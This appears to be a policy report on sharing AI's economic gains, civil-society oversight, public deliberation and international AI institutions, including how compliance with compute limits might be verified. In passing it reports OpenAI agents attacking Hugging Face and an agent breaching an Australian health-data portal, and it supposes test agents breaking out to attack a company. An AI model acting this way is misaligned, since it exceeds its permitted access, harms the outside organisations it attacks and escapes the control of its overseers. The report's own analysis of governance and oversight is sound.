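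**Human rights.** People have a right to food, health care and schooling, and technology is often the best available way to provide them. But this claim applies only until someone's basic needs are met, so it can't justify a payment to a comfortable office worker. The one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day is still far from that point.

**Beneficence.** Someone who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Building frontier models is expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gain. By that standard, almost any sacrifice is small if enough people benefit, so anyone who thinks there are limits to how much people are morally required to sacrifice will probably reject the reply.

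A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a rich country. Nobody chooses where they are born, and sharing technology would make life chances fairer. Libertarians answer that an unfair situation doesn't create duties for people who did nothing to cause it.

**Shared knowledge.** One argument for sharing the gains is that AI developers draw on centuries of science and the writing of millions of people. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't owe anything for benefits they passively receive, but developers actively collect this material and sell what they make from it. A stronger objection is that other businesses, such as bakeries, also depend on centuries of science, and most people think they owe nothing beyond their taxes. Defenders of the argument need to show that AI companies take more than other businesses or give less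 back. Their best example is training on other people's work without paying them.

**Economic justice.** Powerful countries enforce trade and investment rules that help keep others poor, and AI developers profit from the same system. But economists disagree about how much poverty these rules cause, and the governments that wrote them seem more responsible than AI developers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that when governments don't help, the duty to help passes to whoever can. A company would then owe more because its government was negligent, which its shareholders might find unfair.

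Someone could reject two or three of these arguments and still accept that everyone is owed something. But the arguments don't establish how much, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave open how to pay it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so his employer would be among those asked to contribute.

### The windfall clause

A *windfall clause* commits an AI company in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that a windfall begins when a company's annual pre-tax profit reaches 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Their example has four profit brackets, which work like income-tax bands.

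Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of the total.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| **0.1% to 1%** | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| **1% to 10%** | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| **Above 10%** | 50% | $0 | $0 |
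| **Total** | | **$2,400 billion** | **$250.8 billion** |

The company would give away about 10% of its profit. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is $31 each. If it all went to the poorest tenth, they would get about $306 each, more than a quarter of a year's income for someone living on $3 a day.

The small payments in the second bracket are meant to get companies used to paying before much is at stake. In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent, made more than $130 billion after tax in 2025, so it would now owe a few hundred million dollars if it had signed.

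O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early would be cheap for a company. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might recruit researchers more easily and face less political hostility.

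The expected cost rises steeply as the windfall gets closer. If the company had a 10% chance of owing the money starting in ten years, the same method would put the expected cost at about $170 billion. The higher figure would also matter legally. Delaware's courts give directors wide freedom to make donations that are reasonable and good for the company, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect a court to judge the clause by its expected cost when the company signed. A promise expected to cost $649 million would therefore be much easier to defend to shareholders than one expected to cost $170 billion.

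No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. A company that signed one might lose investors to rivals that hadn't. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying in shares to reduce this problem, but say the clause might not be worth pursuing if it inevitably created bad incentives.

**Could anyone enforce it?** The contract could cover a company's subsidiaries, so the company couldn't avoid paying by moving profits between them. Selling a valuable AI system to an outsider at full value wouldn't avoid payment either, because the proceeds would count as profit. The contract would be harder to enforce if the company sold the system before anyone else knew what it was worth. In a forum discussion of the clause, Greenman describes a shareholder who privately believes that one of a company's business units has a 30% chance of producing a windfall. If the company sold that unit cheaply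 to a friendly buyer, the fund meant to receive the money would struggle to prove its loss.

**Would the company keep its promise?** Google said in 2004 that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year. OpenAI's profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent, lasted only until investors wanted it removed. A company earning 2% of the world's income would have far more power to escape a contract than OpenAI had, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

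The clause also needs someone to receive and distribute the money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, worked on a design for a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would own a share. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, argues for a global dividend. But CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the organisation now called the Windfall Trust as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. A company that owed a windfall today might therefore have no suitable organisation to pay.

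### Taxes on profits and computing

A government doesn't need a company's consent to tax it, and voters can remove the politicians who spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues see taxation as more legitimate than their own proposal in these respects. The main drawback of taxation is that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, and most frontier developers are American. A Kenyan would have no legal claim to the revenue, even if she had a strong moral claim to a share of the gains.

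Companies can also shift profits abroad. The International Growth Centre (IGC, 2025) found that about 17% of the windfall profits that oil and mining companies made between 2016 and 2023 ended up with affiliates in tax havens. Governments still collected substantial revenue, which rose roughly in line with commodity prices. AI companies may be harder to tax because they can assign the rights to their software to a subsidiary abroad, while a mine has to stay where the ore is.

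A tax on computing power would avoid part of this problem, since data centres are hard to hide. But companies would owe it even when they were losing money, and they would pass some of the cost on to customers such as hospitals and schools. Developers might also build their next data centres abroad.

In a 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. On OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. AI companies' revenue would have to be much larger, or the tax rate much higher, before any AI tax could replace many lost wages.

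### Public shares in AI companies

A government that owns part of a company gains when the company's value rises, even if it reports no profit. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", and in June President Trump said Americans could become partners in AI companies. People in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*.

Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He argues in Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and must therefore benefit humanity. But his fund would pay only Americans, even though his argument gives a Brazilian novelist the same claim as an American one.

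Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). If it paid out 3% a year, the rate Norway uses as a guide for its oil fund, each American would get about $600 a year. Stakes of 1% to 5% in the same companies would pay only $12 to $60. AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund would have to raise most of this money by selling shares.

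Supporters often point to Norway and Alaska. Norway has invested its oil revenue since the 1990s, and its fund now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the 2025 payment was $1,000.

These funds show that a government can turn a windfall into lasting public wealth. But Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that financed these funds. Norway and Alaska control their oil, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. Norway also spreads its money across thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders's fund would start with shares in a few companies in one industry.

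That concentration makes the fund riskier, but it also lets the fund act as insurance against job losses. If AI replaces many workers, the shares should rise sharply just when those workers need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares will lose value, but people will probably keep their jobs. The insurance would work poorly if competition gave the gains to AI's customers instead of its developers.

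Prospect reports that economists warn a government running a deficit would have to borrow to build a wealth fund. This is a good objection to buying shares, but a weaker one to receiving them as a tax or a gift. The government could still sell those shares to reduce its debt, so keeping them would be a bet that they would return more than the interest saved by selling them.

Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A government with half of OpenAI's shares would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a model. Critics cited in Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund* also worry about political influence over the industry. Sanders wants that influence so the public can block harmful decisions. Non-voting shares would spread the money without giving the president more control, but the financial conflict would remain.

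Governments can also break promises to pay people from public funds. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision.

### Free access and falling prices

Governments and companies can also share AI itself. In 2025 Estonia launched a programme to give secondary-school students free access to AI tools, and India began offering researchers and start-ups subsidised computing power. That November, OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans. Such an offer also wins customers, so it may last only as long as the company is competing for them.

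People who trust markets think competition will spread most of the gains from AI without a special scheme. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products.

The early evidence on AI fits this pattern, since the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen steeply. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, while the leading companies earned only about $7 billion from it there. Surveys like these give rough figures, but the gap is very large.

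Investors seem to expect the developers to keep more of the gains in future. They valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed, which would make little sense if competition were about to eliminate its profits. OpenAI is still losing money, so its investors are subsidising its customers, and they won't do that forever. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI may favour one or a few dominant firms, because larger companies can spread the cost of data and development over more customers.

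Low prices also don't help everyone. Two billion people have no internet access, and a translator who loses a $40,000 job gains little from a cheap translation app. Competition can lower prices and still leave some workers much worse off, so it is a poor substitute for insurance against losing a job.

### What has to be settled early

A windfall clause, like a deal between countries racing to build superintelligence, has to be agreed before anyone expects to win. Waiting is much less risky for schemes that a government can impose later and adjust to what happens.

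Anthropic has proposed a plan, summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, that would increase support as unemployment rises. It would begin now with investment accounts for citizens and insurance for workers whose wages fall. If unemployment reached recession levels, the government would expand unemployment benefits. Regular payments to everyone, and new taxes to fund them, would follow only if unemployment became worse than ever before.

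This keeps the expensive measures in reserve, but unemployment figures could miss people who keep their jobs at lower pay. The government would also need a way to send the payments quickly. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state with about 40,000 people, began paying each resident citizen around $200 every three months from a national trust fund. A country that already runs such a system can increase the payments during a crisis instead of having to build the system first.

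Public stakes are harder to introduce after a company lists. If a government announces a share tax before the listing, new investors can pay less for their shares. If it waits until afterward, the tax takes value from investors who have already paid full price, including pension funds and small savers. Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has not, so a 50% tax on Anthropic's shares would now hurt many more people than its founders and early backers.

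Legislators can wait to tax windfall profits if they will still be willing and able to do so later. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that they will, because a company with windfall profits could spend enormous sums on lobbying. Legislators could instead pass a tax now that applies only to profits above 1% of world output. It would cost companies nothing today and wouldn't require their consent. A company could later lobby for repeal, but getting an existing tax repealed is usually harder than blocking a new one.

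## Civil society and public participation

Most people affected by AI can't hire lobbyists the way companies can. Charities, trade unions, campaign groups, independent researchers and journalists, together called *civil society*, do some of that work for them. These groups can't pass laws, but they matter because governments are often slow to investigate their own programmes and companies have little reason to publicise their own failures.

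### What outside groups have done

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, contained links to family photos of Brazilian children. The group found 170 photos after checking less than 0.0001% of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, confirmed the finding and agreed to remove the links, but removing them did not change the models developers had already trained.

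A lawsuit can stop a system altogether. Dutch human rights groups, supported by a trade union federation, sued their government over SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. A welfare claimant would have struggled to bring the case alone, since officials didn't tell people when SyRI had flagged them.

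Campaigners can also draw attention to decisions that few people would otherwise notice, such as OpenAI's restructuring. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, asked California's attorney general in January 2024 to examine whether OpenAI still operated as a charity. Dozens of Californian nonprofits later formed a coalition, and in April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined academics in an open letter against the plan. The next month OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. State attorneys general were already negotiating with the company, so the campaigners were not solely responsible. They also failed to get the nonprofit's assets moved to an independent charity, which several groups had wanted.

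Unions represent people whose work AI might replace. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't require writers to use AI, and they can't use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The union had bargaining power because its members could stop work together, which is much harder for freelance translators.

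Legislators with few technical staff also rely on outside groups for expertise. An analysis by the California State Assembly names Encode Justice (now Encode), Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53, the AI transparency law that the state's governor signed in September 2025. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. Even with this help, the law had a serious gap, because its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

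Some campaigns fail completely. In June 2023 Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Encode asked Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to hold his meetings on AI in public. He held nine closed-door forums instead. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame this secrecy for the failure of several AI bills, although Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

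### Employees who know what outsiders don't

Employees are often the first to notice a danger, and outside groups can't investigate one they have never heard of. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

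| | People covered | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| **EU rules** | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
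| **US AI Whistleblower Protection Act** | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; weak security that could let someone steal AI technology | Before Congress |

Suppose an engineer warns officials that AI agents in a hacking test could break out and attack another company. SB 53 protects her if she works on such risks and has good reason to expect harm large enough for the law to count as catastrophic. If she expects less harm, she has to show that she reasonably believed the company was violating SB 53.

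To be protected under the EU rules, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaching the AI Act. This test is easier to meet than it sounds, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. But the protection depends on the national laws of EU countries and would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

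The federal bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company wasn't responding properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers this the bill's most important feature. Federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades to protect government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues report that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet this standard.

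SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and it lets courts award legal fees to employees who win a case, according to CalMatters. The federal bill would offer reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025). It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

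Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that the federal bill doesn't explicitly cover a company that ignores its own safety rules. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. European law helps employees in such cases by requiring the employer to prove it had another reason for the dismissal.

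Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

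### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning ways to control how fast AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. A later copy has 1,386 signatures.

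The signatories argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma between developers, and the signatories are part of it themselves. They also argued that society might need the option to buy time, but they did not ask for a pause.

The signatories include leaders of the companies concerned, among them Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google, who preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

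OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Within seven weeks, Amodei had called for a joint slowdown, and both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in late November on how its models' *perplexity* (how badly they predict text, so lower is better) had improved over time, and proposed using that improvement as a measure for pacing.

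Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the Congress elected in November could find 60 Senate votes for an AI bill, but President Trump opposes pacing and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

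The statement also prompted research on whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it could, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, which suggests that slowing frontier development in the United States would slow China too.

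The statement's influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which would have put pressure on the companies anyway. The statement's most plausible effect is that each company now knows that senior people at its rivals also want a way to coordinate, and knows that the rivals know this. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as his reason for signing. This shared knowledge makes an agreement easier to propose, though it doesn't remove the reward for racing ahead.

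### Has public deliberation changed any decisions?

A *citizens' assembly* is meant to be a cross-section of the public, which AI company employees are not. Organisers choose members by lottery, adjust the selection to match the population, and give members time to hear experts and discuss an issue before they make recommendations.

| Exercise | Participants and method | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
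| **British citizens' juries, 2019** | 36 people in two juries, for five days each | Helped shape a regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions |
| **Belgian citizens' panel, 2024** | 60 people over three weekends | Recommendations to the government; no clear change in law |
| **Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023** | About 1,000 Americans, voting online | One principle added to Claude's rules |
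| **OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025** | More than 1,000 people from several countries, judging model answers | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |

The British jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. Their views were useful to the data protection regulator, which was still writing its guidance. The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, two months after European negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, too late to influence the main decisions.

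Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked people to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. They used software that grouped participants by how they voted, which helped them find rules supported across groups. About half the ideas in the resulting list were also in Anthropic's own list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

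The public's rules didn't make the model noticeably worse, which had been a reasonable worry. But Anthropic adopted only one of them, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document written mainly by its own staff.

Another line of research uses AI to run the deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

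Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, and the mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals. The researchers got similar results from an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. No public body had promised to act on the results of these experiments.

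Later work suggests that such tools can handle large numbers of people but may put some off. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on about 4,000 ideas for its future, and Google's software summarised the results. Officials treated the results as advice for a 25-year plan. But *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be worse.

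### Participation without power

In each of these exercises, the organiser or the government decided what to do with the result. This lets a company claim public support for the rules it likes and ignore the others. Even a promise made in advance may not help much. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The 150 members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

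Finding decision-makers who want an assembly's advice, before the assembly meets, can give it more influence. *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024) describes a proposed Global Deliberation Coordinator, which would organise representative global assemblies for governments, companies and international bodies, using an advance commitment to create demand. However, a customer that pays for an assembly's advice can still ignore it. An assembly would have real power only if a law or contract required its recommendations to be followed or put to a vote.

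Advocacy groups may speak for their donors instead of the public. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, partly to find out whether Elon Musk was funding them. Both groups said he wasn't. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff, many of them about to become very rich, are looking for causes to support. Their donations could raise the same suspicion about many more groups.

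Unions are less exposed to this problem because members pay the dues and elect the leaders. For other groups, opinion polls provide a rough check on whether their positions match the public's. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Groups that campaign for such rules are close to majority opinion, whoever funds them. The polls are much weaker evidence of public support for a particular bill.

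### Does AI weaken civic institutions?

The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI damages the institutions that civil society depends on, such as courts, universities and a free press. They use "institution" more broadly than this report does, to include the shared norms and values of a whole field. They describe three ways in which AI causes harm:

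- **Expertise.** People who hand skilled work to AI lose practice, and eventually can't tell when it is wrong.
- **Decisions.** Automation removes the moments when people would have stopped to argue about a choice, so institutions adapt less well.
- **Isolation.** People who deal with a machine instead of one another lose the relationships that hold an institution together.

Hartzog and Silbey believe this happens when people use AI as its designers intended, so preventing misuse wouldn't be enough. If they are right, delaying better rules is risky because the groups that would demand them may be weaker later.

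The prediction that current AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions is much stronger than the evidence for it. It is based mostly on reasoning about how institutions work and how people use AI, not on measurements of institutions before and after they adopt AI. Even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who admires the argument, notes in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that it applies to current AI, not to every possible kind.

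The Habermas Machine helped groups find common ground, which is evidence that AI doesn't always damage civic life. But it also gives some reason for concern, because its users wrote to a computer and never spoke to each other. The experiment didn't test whether they would have formed lasting relationships by talking.

Automation has already damaged public comment on regulations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. One college student had used simple software to submit more than 7 million of them. Language models make it easier to write fake comments that all look different. Citizens' assemblies are harder to flood with fake participants, because the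 organisers choose the members and can meet them in person.

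## International institutions

California's laws and lawsuits cover companies that do business there, and a Belgian citizens' panel advises Belgium, but AI can do harm far outside the place that regulates it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Yet Australian officials have no say in how OpenAI trains its agents in the United States.

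A developer that dislikes one country's rules can also build its next data centre in another, and governments compete for the business. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try.

Governments are reluctant to restrain their own AI developers unilaterally because each fears that doing so will help foreign rivals catch up. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold his country back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

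Domestic law can bind foreign developers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments would cover them. The other 190 or so countries need a wider body mainly so that they have a say in how AI is governed.

### Four jobs and their models

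People who call for an international AI body may want it to agree on facts, set standards, check compliance or develop AI jointly. They usually have an existing organisation in mind.

| Function | Usual model | What that body does |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing on facts** | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded 1988 | Reviews published research; governments approve its main summaries line by line |
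| **Setting standards** | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), created by a 1944 treaty | Writes aviation standards and audits how well governments enforce them |
| **Checking compliance** | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded 1957 | Inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council |
| **Developing jointly** | CERN, the European physics laboratory, founded 1954 | Builds and runs machines too expensive for most members alone |

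The IPCC can assess climate change without doing its own research because most climate data is public, whereas companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. Nine years passed between the IPCC's fifth full assessment, completed in 2014, and its sixth, completed in 2023. An AI panel on that schedule would miss many generations of models.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't fine anyone, but countries have a strong reason to follow its standards. The United States, for example, rates other governments' safety oversight against them and doesn't let airlines from poorly rated countries add American routes. AI products can reach foreign users without landing rights, so *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a substitute. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards, and members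 would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or sell them advanced chips. This could put real pressure on a small country, but probably not on the United States or China. The standards would also have to draw on a much younger science than aviation safety.

IAEA inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check that no nuclear material has gone missing, and they plan around the amount needed for one bomb, which they put at 8 kilograms of plutonium. A trained AI model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone with access can copy. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in the same way. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today and the requirement falls by two-thirds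 each year, it will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years.

CERN has 25 member states and spends about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Anthropic alone has committed more than 40 times as much for a single year, nearly all of it for computing. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Frontier AI has military uses, and publishing everything about a model could help someone build a weapon.

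A "CERN for AI" can mean two different things. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 when announcing a €20 billion fund for large European computing centres, which would add another competitor to the AI race. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes instead that a joint laboratory be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race, if it worked, but it would also concentrate enormous power in one organisation.

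Forethought has suggested Intelsat, the satellite organisation set up in 1964, as a better model. Votes depended on how much each member invested in the system and used it, so the United States began with about 61% of them and lost its majority as other countries joined. A country leading in AI might accept such terms more readily than an equal share. But it would still have to hand over technology that it expects to give it a military advantage, and telephone satellites offered much less of one.

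### What nobody can verify yet

Governments need access and competent staff to agree on facts, and better tests to set useful standards. Neither task requires knowing what is happening inside a rival's data centres, but a limit on training does. So does a joint laboratory with a monopoly, because its members would want proof that nobody was secretly building a competing system.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors might check a limit on training:

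1. Each advanced chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. Developers keep a log of every large training run.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match a run in the logs.
4. Governments track who owns the chips, so that inspectors know where to look.

Inspectors could examine a small random sample of a country's chips. If the country used 1% of its chips for a banned run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one used for the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors couldn't sample chips they didn't know about. A government also has far more resources than an ordinary smuggler to tamper with the hardware.

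*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that the approach is promising but that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices. The devices would have to show whether a country was breaking the rules without exposing its technical secrets.

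Negotiators can write rules that they have the tools to verify. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. Satellites can also find large data centres, so an agreement not to build any above a certain size might be possible soon, though it wouldn't cover what researchers did inside existing ones.

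### Nuclear control came in stages

The same difficulty shaped the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. American advisers concluded in early 1946 that inspection alone wouldn't stop countries from cheating. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

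The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

When the IAEA began in 1957, it promoted peaceful nuclear technology and inspected only what governments agreed to let it inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, expanded its role. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. The five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them for the time being, but had to pursue negotiations on disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

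The Baruch Plan's failure is only weak evidence that 1946 was too early for any international nuclear institution. Under the plan, the United States would give up its nuclear monopoly only after the Soviet Union had opened its territory to inspectors, and the Soviets didn't trust that order. A proposal for the United States to share control of frontier AI once China had accepted inspections would have the same problem. The IAEA, founded in 1957, required much less of both countries, and it already had inspectors and procedures when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

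Crises helped bring about nuclear agreements, but the ideas didn't come from the crises. The UN General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline just eight months after the crisis. This pattern favours drafting agreements and training staff before a crisis, and expecting binding commitments to follow it.

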